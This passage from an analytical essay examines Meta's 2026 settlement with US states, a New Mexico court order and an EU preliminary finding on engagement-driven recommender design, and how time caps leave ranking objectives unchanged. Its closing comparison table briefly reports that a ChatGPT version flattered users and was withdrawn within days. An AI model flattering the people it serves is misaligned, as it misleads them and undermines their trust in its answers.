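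- Meta will limit them by default to two hours a day across its apps, and only a parent can loosen the limit.
- It will block the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging and settings.
- It will interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.
- It will let them choose a non-personalised feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. Meta has to offer this choice every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and can't preselect an answer.

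The judgment took effect the next day and gave Meta six months to make its main product changes, with a four-month deadline for the interruptions and the new feed. Meta will pay the states about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar obligations.

These terms restrict how long teenagers use the apps, but they don't change what the ranking system optimises. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists no change to the ranking objective and no limit on the targets managers set for their teams. The non-personalised feed isn't ranked by predicted engagement, but teenagers get it only if they or their parents choose it. Another term stops Meta from using data about children under 13 to optimise its algorithms, which restricts the data the models learn from without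 changing their objective.

The omission doesn't show that the states thought ranking was harmless. Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wanted. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the agreement but said more would be needed to address the data practices behind the harm.

### A cap leaves the target in place

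A cap still weakens the incentive to keep people scrolling. Suppose three teenagers would use Meta's apps for 30, 90 and 200 minutes a day, and engineers find a change that would raise each person's use by 20%.

| Teenager | Minutes before | Minutes after, without a cap | Gain without a cap | Gain with a 120-minute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 30 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate user | 90 | 108 | 18 | 18 |
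| Heavy user | 200 | 240 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 384 | 64 | 24 |

With the cap, the reward for the change falls from 64 minutes to 24. The cap also cuts the heavy user's time by 80 minutes, which may be its most important benefit. But all the remaining reward comes from getting lighter users to stay longer, so a team judged on time spent would concentrate on them. The target of 46 minutes a day in Meta's milestones was an average for all Instagram users, and a company could reach such an average without anyone exceeding two hours.

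The cap also creates a new boundary to exploit, because videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. A teenager could watch two hours of clips and four 25-minute videos, 220 minutes in total, without breaking the limit.

The settlement anticipates some of this. Compilations of shorter clips and videos padded with silence or a still image don't qualify. Once a teenager reaches the limit, Meta can't suggest switching to long videos or messaging. But a creator can still write a real 22-minute episode that ends on a cliffhanger, and Meta can recommend it before the teenager reaches the limit. Some of these videos will be better for teenagers than the clips they replace, so a shift to longer videos wouldn't prove much. A sudden cluster of videos just over 22 minutes would be more suspicious, because a minute either way should make little difference to quality.

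Someone also has to measure the time users spend. In February 2026, a judge ordered Meta to provide new figures for time spent on its apps after the states argued that it had skewed the earlier ones downward (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*). An independent auditor will oversee compliance with the settlement, can take concerns to the attorneys general, and will receive data on how well the interruptions work. But if they work badly, Meta decides whether to redesign them, and it can leave them unchanged if it has assessed the problem and documented its reasons.

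Meta's rivals can also affect the limits. Meta (2026) said that the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap all do so, Meta will lower the limit on each of its apps to 60 minutes, keep the two-hour total, and run the night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This partly addresses the race between the two video apps described earlier, in which an app that eased off alone would lose out to the other. But it doesn't bind the rivals, which may prefer to take the teenagers Meta turns away.

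### Orders to change the objective

Three weeks before the settlement, Judge Biedscheid had ordered Meta to pay $567 million in the New Mexico nuisance case and to take new safety measures. The measures include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and mandatory warnings, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The order set no deadline for these changes, and Meta said it would appeal.

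Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, so this limit is looser than the one in the settlement, and a teenager could use it up in two weeks. It would still affect the heaviest users. Meta's data, which the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico cited, showed the top 1% of teenagers in the state spending at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook alone.

Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta's algorithm, which was getting better at showing engaging content, could instead get better at serving goals such as safety or education. Judge Biedscheid quoted this testimony in his judgment and found that Meta could optimise for things other than engagement. But News From The States reported that he repeatedly said he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields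 platforms from liability for what users post.

On 10 July 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, by not properly assessing the risks of its design and by relying on safeguards that didn't work (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). DW reported that regulators thought the time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that parental controls took considerable time and technical knowledge to set up. The Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

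That last demand concerns the objective. In February 2026 the Commission had told TikTok to adapt its recommender, without saying in what direction. In *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, the law firm Slaughter and May called the new wording a direct challenge to the key purpose of a recommender system. That description treats engagement as the purpose of recommending, a view Narayanan disputed. The legal basis is also open to challenge. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argued that the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Because the findings are preliminary, Meta doesn't yet have to change anything.

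If the demand becomes binding, Meta could comply on paper and still end up with much the same feed. Suppose it halved the weight on predicted comments but kept launching changes that raised sessions per user in A/B tests. Over the following year, those changes could make the feed as engaging as before without anyone restoring the old weight. To have a lasting effect, an order would therefore have to cover launch metrics and team targets as well as ranking weights.

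A cap is much easier to enforce because an auditor can check it by measuring time, and nobody has to agree on what a good feed contains. To judge whether a recommender has become less engagement-oriented, a regulator needs access to the company's experiments and a standard for how much less is enough. If the regulator also chooses what replaces engagement, it has to decide what people should see, which raises the free-speech problem that worried the New Mexico judge. It could avoid some of that problem by letting the company or its users choose the replacement and checking only that launches no longer depend on engagement.

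### How the corrections compare

| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed | How fast the correction came | What replaced the old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's use of clicks | People hopped between videos that suited them poorly | Staff | About a year | Watch time |
| Angry reactions in MSI | They favoured posts with more misinformation | Data scientists, who confirmed it in 2019 | Weight cut to zero around October 2020 | Nothing: MSI stayed, with new weights |
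| ChatGPT's HH version | Flattery | Some testers before launch, users afterwards | About five days | Nothing: the older model returned, and daily use remained a target |
| Teenagers' use of Meta's apps, in the states' case | Compulsive use | Meta's researchers, then the states | Almost three years from lawsuit to judgment | Nothing: a cap on time |
| Teenagers' use of Meta's apps, in New Mexico | Harm to mental health and sexual exploitation | Meta's researchers, then the state | Two years and eight months from lawsuit to order | Nothing: a looser cap, which Meta is appealing |
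| Instagram and Facebook in Europe | Addictive design | The European Commission | No binding decision as of July 2026 | Nothing yet: the Commission wants less reliance on engagement |

The speed of a correction is weak evidence of who owns the goal. OpenAI was fastest partly because it had an older model ready, while the states had to gather evidence and go to trial. Whether the company kept its target is better evidence. Only YouTube's managers replaced their metric, and because the new one, watch time, also promised commercial growth, even that switch doesn't show that they put viewers ahead of revenue.
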